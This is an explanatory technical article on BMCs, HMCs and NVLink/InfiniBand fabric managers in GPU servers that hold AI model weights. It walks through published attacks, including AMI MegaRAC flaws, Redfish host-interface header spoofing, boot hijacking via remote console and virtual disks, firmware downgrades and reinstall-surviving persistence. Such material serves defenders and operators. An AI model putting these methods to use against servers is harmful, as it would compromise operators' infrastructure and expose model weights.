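# Baseboard management controllers and fabric managers in GPU server clusters

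## What are a baseboard management controller and a fabric manager?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that administrators use to manage the server remotely, even when the server is off. A fabric manager is software that configures, partitions and monitors a high-speed interconnect, such as the links over which graphics processors (GPUs) exchange data directly. The clusters that train and run large AI models have both BMCs, which are standard in data-centre servers of all kinds, and fabric managers, which are used in installations where many processors work on a single job.

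### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical machine in such a cluster. According to NVIDIA, it holds eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, about 2.3 TB in total, and two Intel processors with 2 TB of ordinary memory. The Intel processors, their memory, the disks and the operating system make up the host, the main server that the BMC manages. Programs start on the host, which loads their data and passes the heavy arithmetic to the GPUs.

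NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes two hardware trays. The motherboard tray holds the host's processors and the BMC. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the switch chips that connect them, and another controller called the HGX Management Controller (HMC), named after NVIDIA's HGX multi-GPU boards. The HMC manages the devices on the GPU tray, and administrators reach it through the BMC. On the earlier DGX B200, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, administrators update any part of the GPU tray by sending the BMC one firmware package for the whole tray. Other manufacturers build servers around the same GPU boards and supply their own BMCs. In one such server, described in Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, Dell's BMC does not list the GPU board while the server is off.

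Eight 800-gigabit-per-second network cards connect the GPUs in a DGX B300 to GPUs in other servers. Two NVIDIA BlueField-3 cards carry traffic to storage and to the administration tools that work through the host. The BMC has its own 1-gigabit-per-second port, which connects to the management network, a separate network for BMCs, switches and the operator's tools. The operator is whoever has administrative access to the cluster's BMCs and fabric managers. Administrators call managing a server over this network out-of-band management, because the path to the server does not pass through its operating system.

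In a cluster, the BMCs in each rack also have their own network. Supermicro offers a rack of four eight-GPU B300 servers with a fast network for the 32 GPUs, Ethernet switches for managing the servers through their hosts, and a separate, slower switch for the BMCs. In its deployment guide for DGX B200 clusters, NVIDIA also puts the BMCs on an out-of-band network, separate from the one that carries computation.

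### The BMC as a separate computer

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes BMCs as trusted hardware components that operate separately from the server's operating system and firmware. According to *Lights Out*, an August 2026 slide deck by the security researcher HD Moore, the BMC is physically separate, with its own processor, working memory and flash storage, and it also has its own copy of Linux and list of user accounts. A password for the host therefore does not give access to the BMC, or vice versa. Reinstalling the host's operating system does not wipe the BMC, because the installer writes only to the host's disks.

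When a server is connected to the mains, a standby circuit powers the BMC, which loads its software from flash and begins to accept connections over the management network. The host stays off until someone presses the power button or instructs the BMC to turn it on. When the host shuts down, the BMC keeps running until the mains power is lost. On the DGX B300, a slowly flashing green light means that the BMC has started but the host has not. The DGX B300 has twelve power supplies and needs at least three to boot. With fewer, only the BMC is available.

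NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists the BMC's everyday functions: temperature and fan readings, a GPU inventory, event logs, power control, user accounts, firmware updates and a remote console that shows the server's screen and accepts keyboard input. An engineer can use them to recover a crashed server in another city. They also give anyone with the BMC's administrator password extensive control over the server.

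A BMC's exposure depends partly on how it connects to the network. A BMC with a dedicated management port has its own switch port, so the operator can place it on a network that no host can reach. A BMC with a shared port sends its traffic over an internal connection to the host's network card, which separates the BMC's packets from the host's. Moore points out that the server then has a single switch port with a single set of access rules, written with the host in mind.

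Some servers automatically switch the BMC between its dedicated port and a host network port. Thomas-Krenn's *Remote management Supermicro X12 and H12 Motherboards* describes a failover mode in which the BMC uses the dedicated port if it detects a live cable there, and the host's first network port otherwise. Lenovo's *Network Settings* describes similar rules. Automatic selection is the default on the storage servers that TrueNAS documents, so an installer who leaves the dedicated port empty can accidentally put the BMC on the production network. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B200* recommends an isolated, dedicated network for the BMC, or a separate virtual network if the operator has no dedicated one.

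### IPMI, Redfish and the host interface

The older standard for managing a BMC is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Dell, HP, Intel and NEC announced version 2.0 on 18 February 2004, and Intel (2004) expected more than 160 companies to support it. Its common set of commands allowed one tool to read the sensors of servers from different brands or turn them on and off. Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) states that the companies behind the standard planned no further updates, and encourages the industry to adopt a more modern and secure alternative. Manufacturers did not remove IPMI from their products, however, and the DGX B300 still supports it.

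Redfish, the successor that the promoters gave as an example, comes from DMTF, an industry standards association, and dates from 2015, according to DMTF (2025). It works like a web service. Each component, account or setting has a web address, and a program reads or changes it by sending a request to that address over an encrypted connection. DMTF actively maintains the standard, and *Redfish Release 2025.4 Now Available* (2026) announced a release in January 2026. On NVIDIA's servers, Redfish also covers the GPU tray, because the HMC detects the devices there and NVIDIA includes them in the server's Redfish readings.

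Administrators usually reach a BMC over the management network, but the server's own operating system can also communicate with it through a channel called a host interface, for instance to read a sensor or install firmware. DMTF's *Redfish Host Interface Specification* (2023) defines this interface as an internal network connection that works without any external network and is available even before the operating system has started. The specification requires the same forms of login as for external access. Manufacturers may add a mode that needs no login, but the BMC's administrator must be able to switch it on or off and set its privileges. IPMI has an older internal channel with weaker protection. According to Moore, that channel does not authenticate the host, and OpenBMC, a widely used family of BMC software, runs commands that arrive through it with administrator rights unless someone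 has set up a filter. This design assumes that whoever controls the host is allowed to control the BMC, which is not the case when a customer rents the whole server.

### Where BMC firmware comes from

Much of the world's BMC software belongs to five large families. HPE has iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), Dell has iDRAC (Integrated Dell Remote Access Controller), and Supermicro has its own line, whose current generation runs on a chip from ASPEED (Supermicro, 2025). The American firm AMI develops MegaRAC and supplies it to server manufacturers. OpenBMC is an open-source project of the Linux Foundation, which NVIDIA describes as a framework for building a complete Linux system for a BMC.

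These families overlap. HPE has its own iLO but uses MegaRAC in the Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing, Network World reported. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Vulnerability Bulletins* (2022) named fifteen companies known to have used MegaRAC, including Lenovo, Asus, Gigabyte, NVIDIA and Dell's EMC business, although Dell later said that a MegaRAC flaw did not affect its systems because they run iDRAC. NVIDIA uses more than one family. Its *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* examines AMI firmware that some NVIDIA systems share with much of the industry, while its *BMC Management* describes OpenBMC-based software for the BlueField network cards. Those cards have their own BMCs, according to NVIDIA, so a DGX B300 contains several management computers. Use of OpenBMC seems to be growing. Moore calls it the apparent future and lists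 Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies among its users, and AMI now publishes an edition of its own software under OpenBMC's licence.

Many server brands use BMC software from the same supplier. A company that designs a server board needs BMC software with IPMI, Redfish, a remote console and firmware updates, but few customers choose a server for the quality of these functions. Buying AMI's code and adapting it to the board is cheaper than writing it all from scratch. The buyer of the finished server sees the manufacturer's name and may never learn who wrote its BMC software.

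When AMI fixes a flaw, the patch has to pass down the same chain. Manufacturers must build it into their own updates and notify their customers, and operators must then take machines out of service to install it. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, over a dozen manufacturers are downstream of AMI. For the flaw that the security company disclosed there, HPE released its update on 20 March and Lenovo apparently not until 17 April. Cloud companies add to the concentration by buying many interchangeable servers. If one BMC in a data centre is vulnerable, Eclypsium considers it highly likely that hundreds or thousands of others share the flaw.

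### NVLink, NVSwitch, InfiniBand and their managers

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share a model must constantly exchange intermediate results. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and NVSwitch is the switch chip that joins many of these links so that every GPU can reach every other at full speed. In the DGX B300, each GPU has nine links to each of two NVSwitch chips. According to the cloud company Vultr, any two GPUs in the preceding B200 generation can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, about nine times the capacity of an 800-gigabit network port. Traffic between servers uses InfiniBand, a high-speed network common in scientific computing, or fast Ethernet.

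NVIDIA Fabric Manager, the product for NVSwitch, sets up the links that join the GPUs into a single memory fabric and monitors those links for errors. Operators can also use it to divide the GPUs into partitions whose members can communicate only with one another. For InfiniBand, the management software discovers the switches and ports, assigns addresses and works out the routes between them. NVIDIA's InfiniBand product, Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), adds monitoring and control of partitions across the cluster.

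These two kinds of fabric manager have become more similar. NVIDIA (2019), in a user guide since extended to the B300 generation, explains that the newer NVSwitch chips share part of their design with InfiniBand switches. The NVLink Subnet Manager, a companion program adapted from InfiniBand software, now fills in the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager handles the GPU side. On a single server, both programs run as background services under an ordinary Linux system. Unlike a BMC, they are not out-of-band, and who can tamper with them depends on where they run. In NVIDIA's larger GB200 systems, the NVLink switches sit in separate trays, each with its own BMC and operating system.

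### How vulnerabilities are numbered and scored

Public records of flaws in this software use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers to identify individual vulnerabilities, so that manufacturers and researchers can be sure they mean the same one. The records also use CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) scores to rate each vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage the attack does.

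NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the HMC on NVIDIA's Hopper boards (the H100 generation) that may let someone with administrative access to the BMC become an administrator of the HMC too. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists it at 8.1 (high). Six months later, a flaw with the same description appeared for the B300 and related systems. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) rates that one 6.7 (medium) because the attacker needs local access and high privileges to begin with. Network exposure also affects the score. Eclypsium rated its AMI flaw 10.0 where the BMC is open to the internet and 9.6 where an attacker must first reach a neighbouring network. These scores don't reflect what the server holds, whether test data or a company's most valuable model.

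### Model weights on the machine

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Encryption can protect them on disk and on the way to the server. But a GPU has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers, so the software decrypts the weights into host memory and GPU memory, where they stay while the model is in use. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, and the GPU memory of one DGX B300 could hold two such models. Confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts and isolates a workload, aims to prevent even the machine's operator from reading the weights. Many developers rent their servers, so another company may administer the BMCs and fabric managers of the machines that hold their weights in memory.

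## What can someone who controls a BMC do to the server?

A BMC administrator can monitor the server, cut its power, use its keyboard and screen, choose what it boots from and replace its firmware. These are product features, so anyone with the administrator's password can use them without exploiting a flaw. Only some models allow direct access to the host's memory.

Accounts below administrator level have some of these powers too. Moore extracted the privilege level that manufacturers' firmware assigns to each IPMI command. An operator account, one level below administrator, can usually switch the host's power and choose its boot device. In 19 of 22 product entries, the firmware assigned the host's text console to a level below ordinary user. Moore notes that these levels come from the firmware's lists, and that devices may enforce different ones.

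He also sorted 1,498 command entries from 19 manufacturers by what they reach on the host:

| What the commands reach | Entries |
|---|---|
| Text console, screen, virtual disks and power | 460 |
| Crash records, memory-module data and start-up codes | 381 |
| Firmware settings, firmware passwords and boot order | 405 |
| Processor registers, host memory or firmware flash | 252 |

The same command can appear in several entries, and no single BMC supports them all.

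### Sensors, logs and power

NVIDIA says the BMC on the DGX B300 reports temperatures, component health and the power that each GPU is drawing. The BMC collects these readings without the host's operating system, so disk encryption and Secure Boot don't affect them. The readings contain no model data, but they show when the GPUs are busy. Crash records are more sensitive because on some products they include the contents of processor registers.

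A BMC administrator can delete logs as well as read them. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray*, a guide to the GB200, explains how to clear the event logs of the BMC and the HMC. An operator who wants a record that an intruder cannot erase therefore has to copy the logs to another machine.

The BMC can signal the host to shut down cleanly, or cut its power without warning, which the operating system cannot prevent. On the GB200 it can also simulate pulling out the power cord, or set the host to stay off when mains power returns. The BMC can also control GPU power limits. In NVIDIA's example for the B300, a GPU has a limit of 700 watts within an allowed range of 200 to 1,000. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that sets such limits through Redfish on several DGX generations. Someone with the same access could slow a training run without crashing it by lowering them.

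Many of the stronger attacks also depend on power control, because the host has to restart before a new boot device or firmware setting takes effect. A restart interrupts the server's work, which the operator is likely to notice. It also clears the model weights from memory, so an attacker who wants to copy them from there must wait until someone loads them again.

### Remote console, boot disks and firmware settings

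If the operating system is running normally, an attacker at the remote console still faces its login prompt, but may be able to get around it by restarting the server. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (Soler and Waisman, 2018) describes restarting a Linux host through a Dell iDRAC and interrupting the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, to get an administrator's command line instead of the usual login. A boot-loader password blocks this method, as does disk encryption that requires someone to type a passphrase at every start.

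Soler and Waisman, who worked at the security company Immunity, thought a virtual boot disk was a much better option. The BMC can make a disk image on another machine look like a CD drive attached to the host. Administrators use this feature to install operating systems, and NVIDIA's example for the B300 attaches an Ubuntu installer. An attacker can attach their own image, boot the host from it and alter the operating system on the host's disks. Soler and Waisman called both methods "very noisy" because they require a restart.

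Disk encryption stops a foreign system from reading the disks unless that system can obtain the key. With Secure Boot, the host's firmware runs only boot programs that a trusted party has signed. An attacker can still boot a standard Linux installer on most servers, because they accept its signature. Signed programs can also have flaws that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. Binarly (2026) describes one, CVE-2025-3052, in a module signed with a Microsoft certificate. The flaw affected any device that trusted the certificate until Microsoft added 14 entries to the list of programs that Secure Boot rejects.

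Dell's servers have another path from the BMC to the host. At start-up, the host's firmware loads maintenance tools from virtual disks that the iDRAC supplies. Moore points out that before any operating system starts, the host's processor runs whatever the BMC provides on those disks. The product is designed to work this way, so someone who takes over the iDRAC doesn't need another flaw to use this path.

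The BMC can also change the host's firmware settings directly. A B300 administrator can list the settings, choose new values for the next start, reorder the boot devices or restore the factory defaults. A firmware password protects the on-screen settings menu, but it may not block changes made through the BMC. Moore's inventory includes commands from Cisco, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro that, between them, access setup options, boot order and firmware passwords.

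### Replacing firmware

Operators routinely update firmware through the BMC. On the B300, NVIDIA says they can update the BMC itself, the host's firmware, the power supplies, the PCIe switches and several other chips. These chips include the external roots of trust, which check the firmware of the BMC and the host. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0* (2025) covers updates to the BMC, the host's firmware and parts of the baseboard that carries the GPUs.

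Anyone with an administrator account can install the manufacturer's own firmware. Modified firmware is harder to install because the server should reject any image the manufacturer has not signed. An attacker can get around this check by installing an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The B300 normally blocks older versions, but NVIDIA documents an override. Moore used forced downgrades in his attacks on BMCs.

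Some checks on updates are also faulty. Moore found that one manufacturer's update process used only a checksum. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker can recalculate it after altering the file. Another manufacturer's BMC read the key for checking signatures from a file that users could replace. NVIDIA found a flaw, CVE-2024-10237, in how Supermicro's BMCs validated uploaded images. According to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, the first fix was incomplete and led to a second vulnerability, CVE-2025-7937.

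The GB200 also has hardware write protection, which NVIDIA recommends enabling after firmware updates. A BMC administrator can disable it through the same interface used to enable it, so it offers little protection against someone with an administrator account.

### NVIDIA's attack on AMI firmware

NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team combined several of these features with software flaws. While examining NVIDIA hardware, the team found remotely exploitable bugs in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, according to InfoconDB's *Breaking BMC* (2023), a record of the team's talk at the DEF CON security conference. The researchers had no source code, so they reverse engineered the firmware from a device image. NVIDIA reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits.

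They began with the IPMI login. Since 2013, researchers have known that IPMI 2.0 lets a caller who has a valid username obtain a hash, a value calculated from the account's password, before logging in. The caller can then test password guesses on another computer without triggering a lockout. To find a valid username, the team measured how long the BMC took to respond to each guess. AMI's code compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so the response time showed how many characters were correct.

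The BMC's firmware also stored passwords insecurely, encrypting them but keeping the keys beside them. The team retrieved the whole list of accounts through a programming interface that could query the password database, and decrypted the passwords.

Another interface let a logged-in user read and write any address in the memory of the program that handled IPMI. The program always loaded at the same place in memory, so the team could find a hidden file-download function and switch it on. A separate flaw let downloads reach files outside the intended folder, and the team used it to obtain the BMC's own password file. These functions were active by default.

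An attacker could exploit one vulnerability without logging in. While processing a login attempt, the firmware copied input into a fixed-size area of memory without checking its length. Input that was too long overwrote neighbouring memory, and the team used this to run their own code on the BMC.

Modern systems can defend against this kind of attack in several ways. They can stop the processor from running data as code, place a check value in memory that reveals an overflow, and load programs at unpredictable addresses. They can also restrict where a program may jump and isolate it from the rest of the system. The team found none of these protections in the BMC's firmware, and NVIDIA says their absence made the vulnerability easy to exploit.

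With full access to the BMC, the team took over the host. Through the remote console, it changed the options that the boot loader passes to the operating system and got a command line on the host without a username or password. Secure Boot was off, but according to NVIDIA, an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC if no firmware password protected the settings. The host's disk was unencrypted, so the team could read its files, including old firmware update images that helped it study the BMC's original software.

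The team also found an interface that let the BMC read and write the flash chip that holds the host's firmware settings. The team disabled Secure Boot by changing entries on the chip directly, and NVIDIA says it tested and confirmed this method. A firmware password protects the settings menu, but this attack didn't use the menu. NVIDIA doesn't describe testing whether a password would have stopped the attack.

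Disk encryption would have kept the files unreadable at first. It protects less against an attacker who can wait, because someone who controls the start-up process may be able to alter the program that later receives the decryption key.

NVIDIA reported the vulnerabilities to AMI for patching, and published its own CVE numbers in parallel to speed up the response. Patches close the flaws that the team used to enter the BMC, but the console attack on the host used only ordinary features. Someone who entered through one of the login flaws that Eclypsium found in AMI's firmware, or who had the administrator's password, could carry out the same attack.

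### Reading and writing host memory

The attacks on the host described so far involve a restart. Some BMCs can read and write the host's memory directly, so an attacker could copy data from a running server without interrupting it. These BMCs connect to the host over PCIe, the internal bus that also connects graphics and network cards. Devices on this bus can access memory without going through the processor.

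Security researchers first demonstrated such attacks on older servers. Soler and Waisman credit Fabien Périgaud, Alexandre Gazet and Joffrey Czarny with showing in 2018 that HPE's iLO4 could reach the host's memory. In 2019, according to Moore, researchers used this access to read the encryption keys from a host locked by NotPetya, malware that encrypts a computer's disks. The same year, Nicolas Iooss read host memory from a Dell iDRAC. But not every iDRAC had the necessary connection, and Soler and Waisman did not find it on the system they examined.

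On the iLO4, the BMC can access 16 MB of the host's memory at a time through a fixed window. This requires no host password or software on the host, and the operating system cannot detect it. In a second set of slides, from August 2026, Moore reports that HPE's host driver, when loaded, exposes all of the host's memory. He calls it "trivial" to go from there to running code on the host.

BMCs with ASPEED chips are harder to use in this way. According to Moore, the AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the first 4 GB of the host's memory addresses, or about 0.2% on a host with 2 TB of memory. The newer AST2600 has a channel that can write to much higher addresses but cannot read from them. Moore describes the ASPEED work as unfinished.

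An IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, can block these attacks. Moore says it "can actually matter" on ASPEED systems, but he also lists ways to change the host's firmware configuration so that the host starts with the IOMMU disabled. The protection therefore depends partly on preventing the BMC from changing that configuration. These demonstrations all concern the host's ordinary memory, not the separate memory on the GPUs.

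Moore's company, runZero, tried to build a complete chain of attacks from the network to the host: open a session without a password, become BMC administrator, run code on the BMC, install firmware and run code on the host. Moore's table covers HPE's iLO4, iLO5 and iLO6, several generations of Supermicro boards, Dell's iDRAC 10, OpenBMC's IPMI software and NVIDIA's BlueField-3. It separates steps that runZero demonstrated from those that worked only under certain conditions. Moore calls the result "mostly complete (if spotty)". In his other slides, he says combining bugs gave the researchers administrator or root access, but replacing the firmware was difficult and reaching the host was harder still.

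On a BlueField-3, the "host" in these steps is the card, not the server that contains it, because the BMC NVIDIA describes resets the card's own processor and network functions. An attacker who controlled the BlueField-3 cards in a DGX B300 might be able to interfere with the server's storage and administration traffic.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* states that the company will publish technical details of each vulnerability when the disclosure process with the affected manufacturer ends, so other researchers can check the results only as those details are published.

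### From the BMC to the GPU board

An attacker who controls the host can use the host's own software, without the HMC, to load data into GPU memory and copy it out, unless confidential computing prevents this. The HMC matters because it provides a path from the BMC to the GPU board that bypasses the host's operating system.

NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 describes how an administrator can use the BMC to restart the HMC, restore its factory settings, erase its storage and update the firmware. NVIDIA warns that a forced restart of the HMC may also restart the host or cause data loss. On the B300, NVIDIA does not support three of the restart and shutdown actions on the HMC, "for security reasons".

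Two vulnerabilities allowed a BMC administrator to become an administrator of the HMC. The first, CVE-2024-0114, affected Hopper boards with HGX software versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. According to the GCVE vulnerability database, NVIDIA found it internally and published it in March 2025. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported that version 1.6.0 fixed it. The second, CVE-2025-23337, affected early software for the GB200, GB300 and B300. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the fix that September.

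Both CVE records assign the flaw to the same category, in which debugging access wrongly exposes an internal part of a system. Both list code execution, information disclosure and data tampering as possible effects. CISA's assessments, from March and September 2025, list no known exploitation of either.

The Hopper vulnerability has a higher severity score than the newer one (8.1 versus 6.7) because NVIDIA judged that its effects extended beyond the vulnerable component. Both scores assume the same access and privileges. However, NVIDIA rated the confidentiality impact of the Hopper flaw as low and that of the newer one as high, according to the GCVE database. An operator who is mainly worried about theft of model weights might therefore care more about the newer vulnerability.

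It isn't clear whether an HMC administrator could read the weights. NVIDIA's public documentation covers GPU inventory, sensor readings, power limits and firmware updates, but neither describes nor rules out reading GPU memory through the HMC. The CVE records mention information disclosure but don't specify what could be disclosed. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a specification for out-of-band management of the Hopper eight-GPU board, but gives only its document number in NVOnline, the company's portal for partners. Without that specification, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the HMC can do to a GPU.

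### Why a compromise survives a reinstall

An operator who suspects an intrusion may wipe or replace the server's disks and reinstall the operating system. This removes malicious software from the disks but not from the BMC, which has its own flash chip on the motherboard. An attacker who still controls the BMC can use the remote console or a virtual boot disk to take over the new system.

Updating the BMC's firmware may not remove an attacker. On a Dell iDRAC, Soler and Waisman added a scheduled task that regularly opened a connection to their own computer. The task survived restarts and firmware updates because they had stored it in a data area of the flash that the update did not erase. They also noted that antivirus and other security products generally didn't check BMCs.

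Moore found a similar weakness in about four generations of one manufacturer's BMCs. An administrator can save the BMC's settings to a backup file and restore them later, but the BMC did not check who had created the file. An attacker could alter a backup so that restoring it added a program that the BMC would run every time it started. The attack did not require new firmware, and a reset did not remove the program.

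Compromised BMC firmware can also interfere with its own replacement. Administrators usually install updates through the BMC and rely on it to report which version is running. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE's iLO4 in 2021, faked firmware upgrades while keeping itself in place. An attacker may also have changed the host's firmware, which, like the BMC's, is on a flash chip that reinstalling the operating system does not overwrite.

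The external roots of trust in NVIDIA's newer servers make it harder to hide altered firmware. On the GB200, an administrator can query these chips for the signature type of the BMC and HMC firmware. But the query goes through the BMC's own Redfish service, so a compromised BMC could falsify an unsigned response. With attestation, the root of trust signs its report, so the operator can detect any change. An operator can learn little from a valid firmware signature about accounts and scheduled tasks, which the BMC stores as data and which change during normal use.

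## What did Eclypsium find in AMI MegaRAC firmware?

Between December 2022 and March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed eight vulnerabilities in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The latest, CVE-2024-54085, let anyone who could reach a BMC's Redfish service create an administrator account without a password. In June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium concentrated on Redfish, while NVIDIA's researchers attacked the same firmware mainly through IPMI.

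### The leaked source code

Eclypsium's research began with stolen AMI code. The code leaked as a result of an August 2021 attack by the ransomware group RansomExx on Gigabyte, one of the manufacturers that use MegaRAC, according to The Hacker News (2023). Eclypsium learned of the leak a year later. Its July 2023 disclosure, *BMC&C*, says the criminals had forgotten to link to the last part of the archive. Eclypsium found that part by guessing its file name, and wrote scripts to cope with a connection that kept failing.

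Eclypsium thought these obstacles had probably kept others from analysing the code, but it looked for flaws in case someone had done so anyway. Attackers could also find the same flaws without the leak. MegaRAC firmware images are not encrypted, so they could decompile one, turning the machine code back into readable code.

### Five flaws in December 2022 and January 2023

The first disclosure, Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022), covered three vulnerabilities. The company held back two more until January 2023 to give AMI time to prepare fixes.

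| Vulnerability | Score | What it allowed | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-40259 | 9.9 | Running commands on the BMC as root, the account with full control | Any BMC account, even at the lowest level |
| CVE-2022-40242 | 8.3 | Logging in to the BMC's command line as root | Network access and a default password |
| CVE-2022-2827 | 7.5 | Finding out which usernames exist | Network access |
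| CVE-2022-26872 | 8.3 | Choosing a new password for someone else's account | The username, and a password reset in progress |
| CVE-2022-40258 | 5.3 | Cracking stolen passwords more easily | A copy of the password file |

CVE-2022-40259 came from a part of the Redfish service that passed text from a request into a system command without sanitizing it. For CVE-2022-40242, Eclypsium found the root account's password hash in the firmware, cracked it, and found mentions of the password online dating back to 2014. Some devices have this account disabled.

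Two of the other flaws concerned password resets. The reset page's response revealed whether a username existed. On devices that send reset codes by email, the BMC did not check that the person setting the new password was the one who had entered the code, so an attacker who got the timing right could set it instead.

The last flaw was in how MegaRAC stored passwords. Older devices hashed them with MD5, an outdated method, and added the same salt to every password. A salt is extra data that should differ between accounts. If it is shared, an attacker can test each guess against all the accounts at once instead of cracking them separately.

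An attacker could combine these flaws by finding a valid username, guessing its password and then using CVE-2022-40259 to become root. Eclypsium also found that the MegaRAC build it tested included an outdated version of a third-party library, with a vulnerability that the library's developers had fixed in June 2022. AMI must therefore also pass on patches from its own suppliers.

### Two flaws in July 2023

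The next disclosure concerned the host interface. MegaRAC offered the optional mode in which requests from the host need no login, so the software needed a reliable way to verify that a request came from the host.

The BMC relied partly on headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request, to recognize internal requests. CVE-2023-34329 let an attacker on the network forge certain headers so that the BMC treated an outside request as an internal one. On a server shipped with the no-login mode enabled, the attacker could then do anything an administrator could do through Redfish, including creating accounts. Eclypsium scored the flaw at 9.1. The published breakdown of that score assumes the attacker already has high privileges, although the accompanying text describes an attack without any credentials.

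The second flaw, CVE-2023-34330, was a development feature that AMI had left on by default. It let a Redfish user send code to the BMC, which ran it as root. The feature accepted code only over the host interface, so an attacker normally had to be on the host. An attacker who also forged the headers could use it from elsewhere on the network, and Eclypsium scored the two flaws together at 10.

If the no-login mode was off, the attacker needed credentials for a BMC account, but one with the lowest privileges was enough. An attacker who had taken over the host's operating system could also exploit both flaws, even if the BMC's network cable was not plugged in.

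Eclypsium said it withheld the header names because an attacker could write the exploit in one line. AMI published its own advisories but did not respond to The Record's requests for comment.

### CVE-2024-54085

Eclypsium said AMI's patch for CVE-2023-34329 worked, but Eclypsium then found another way to pass as the host. A web server on the BMC passes each request to a separate program that runs the Redfish service. That program decided whether a request came from inside the server by comparing an address in one of the request's headers with the host interface's internal address. The sender could influence that header, so someone elsewhere on the network could supply the internal address and be treated as the trusted host without logging in.

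On Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54* (recorded July 2025), Vlad Babkin, the researcher who discovered the flaw, attributed it to the two programs processing the header differently. He called it one of the easiest bugs to exploit. Eclypsium's March 2025 post included working code that created an administrator account on the HPE Cray XD670. With that account, an attacker could log in to the BMC's web pages and use all its remote features.

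The account does not give the attacker root access to the BMC's Linux system. Paul Asadoorian, who hosts the podcast, explained that the attacker would need another flaw to run code there. Babkin suggested several that would work, including those NVIDIA found in the IPMI software, because some manufacturers may never have patched them. But an attacker who wants to control the host doesn't need root on the BMC, because any administrator can use the remote console and virtual boot disks.

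The 2023 and 2025 flaws are so similar that Eclypsium's tests for them differ by about one line, according to Asadoorian, but the company could not say whether the 2025 flaw resulted from an incomplete fix. The faulty check depends on several internal components, and a later change to any of them could have reintroduced the flaw after the original patch fixed it. For the same reason, Eclypsium expected to find more affected devices. In either case, MegaRAC was still using information from the request to decide where the request came from. Checking which network connection the request arrived on would be safer, because an outside sender cannot change that by editing a header.

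### Which servers Eclypsium tested

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server comparable to NVIDIA's DGX machines. It tested firmware versions 1.09 and 1.13 on a physical server and in an emulator, a program that imitates the BMC's hardware so the firmware can run on an ordinary computer. It tested version 1.17, the latest at the time, only in the emulator.

The company also tested the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U only in an emulator. It read the code for an ASRockRack device without running it. Emulation is fairly good evidence for this kind of flaw, because the mistake is in the web software and doesn't depend on the circuit board. Reading code is weaker evidence, since another component could block the attack in practice.

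Manufacturers later identified more affected products. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Lenovo among the makers of affected servers, and an NVD change log lists nine NetApp products. Dell's servers run iDRAC, but Eclypsium's Wes Dobry said in the podcast that some Dell switches use MegaRAC and had the new vulnerability.

### Internet exposure and the severity score

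Eclypsium searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found roughly 1,000 MegaRAC systems that might be vulnerable. The search did not show which firmware each system ran. When Asadoorian repeated the search in July 2025, he got between 1,200 and 1,400 results, some of which Shodan labelled as honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers).

Most BMCs in data centres don't appear in such searches because they have no public address. Babkin assumed that a medium-sized data centre has at least 50,000 servers, each with a BMC on an internal network, and said that any number of them, including none, might run MegaRAC. An attacker who breaks into an administrator's computer may be able to reach all of these BMCs, and attacking a thousand servers takes little more effort than attacking one.

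Eclypsium used version 3 of CVSS to score the flaw 10.0 for a BMC exposed to the internet and 9.6 for one on an adjacent network. The formula adds a number for impact to a number for ease of exploitation, multiplies the total by 1.08 because the attack affects more than the BMC itself, and caps the result at 10. The impact is about 6.0 in both cases, since the attacker gains the same control. Ease of exploitation is about 3.9 for an attack from anywhere and 2.8 for one from an adjacent network. The result is 10.7 for the internet case, capped at 10.0, and 9.6 for the adjacent case.

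A separate management network therefore lowers the score by only 0.4, although it may be the main obstacle an attacker faces. Nobody had reported attacks on such flaws sooner, which Babkin thought might be because these networks are hard to reach or because attacks had gone unnoticed. Under CVSS version 4, Eclypsium's scores are 10.0 and 9.4.

### How the patch reached operators

AMI reserved the vulnerability's CVE number on 28 November 2024 and published the entry on 11 March 2025, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), so it probably knew of the flaw more than three months before the public did. AMI fixed the two affected generations of its software in versions 12.7 and 13.5, which server manufacturers then had to adapt.

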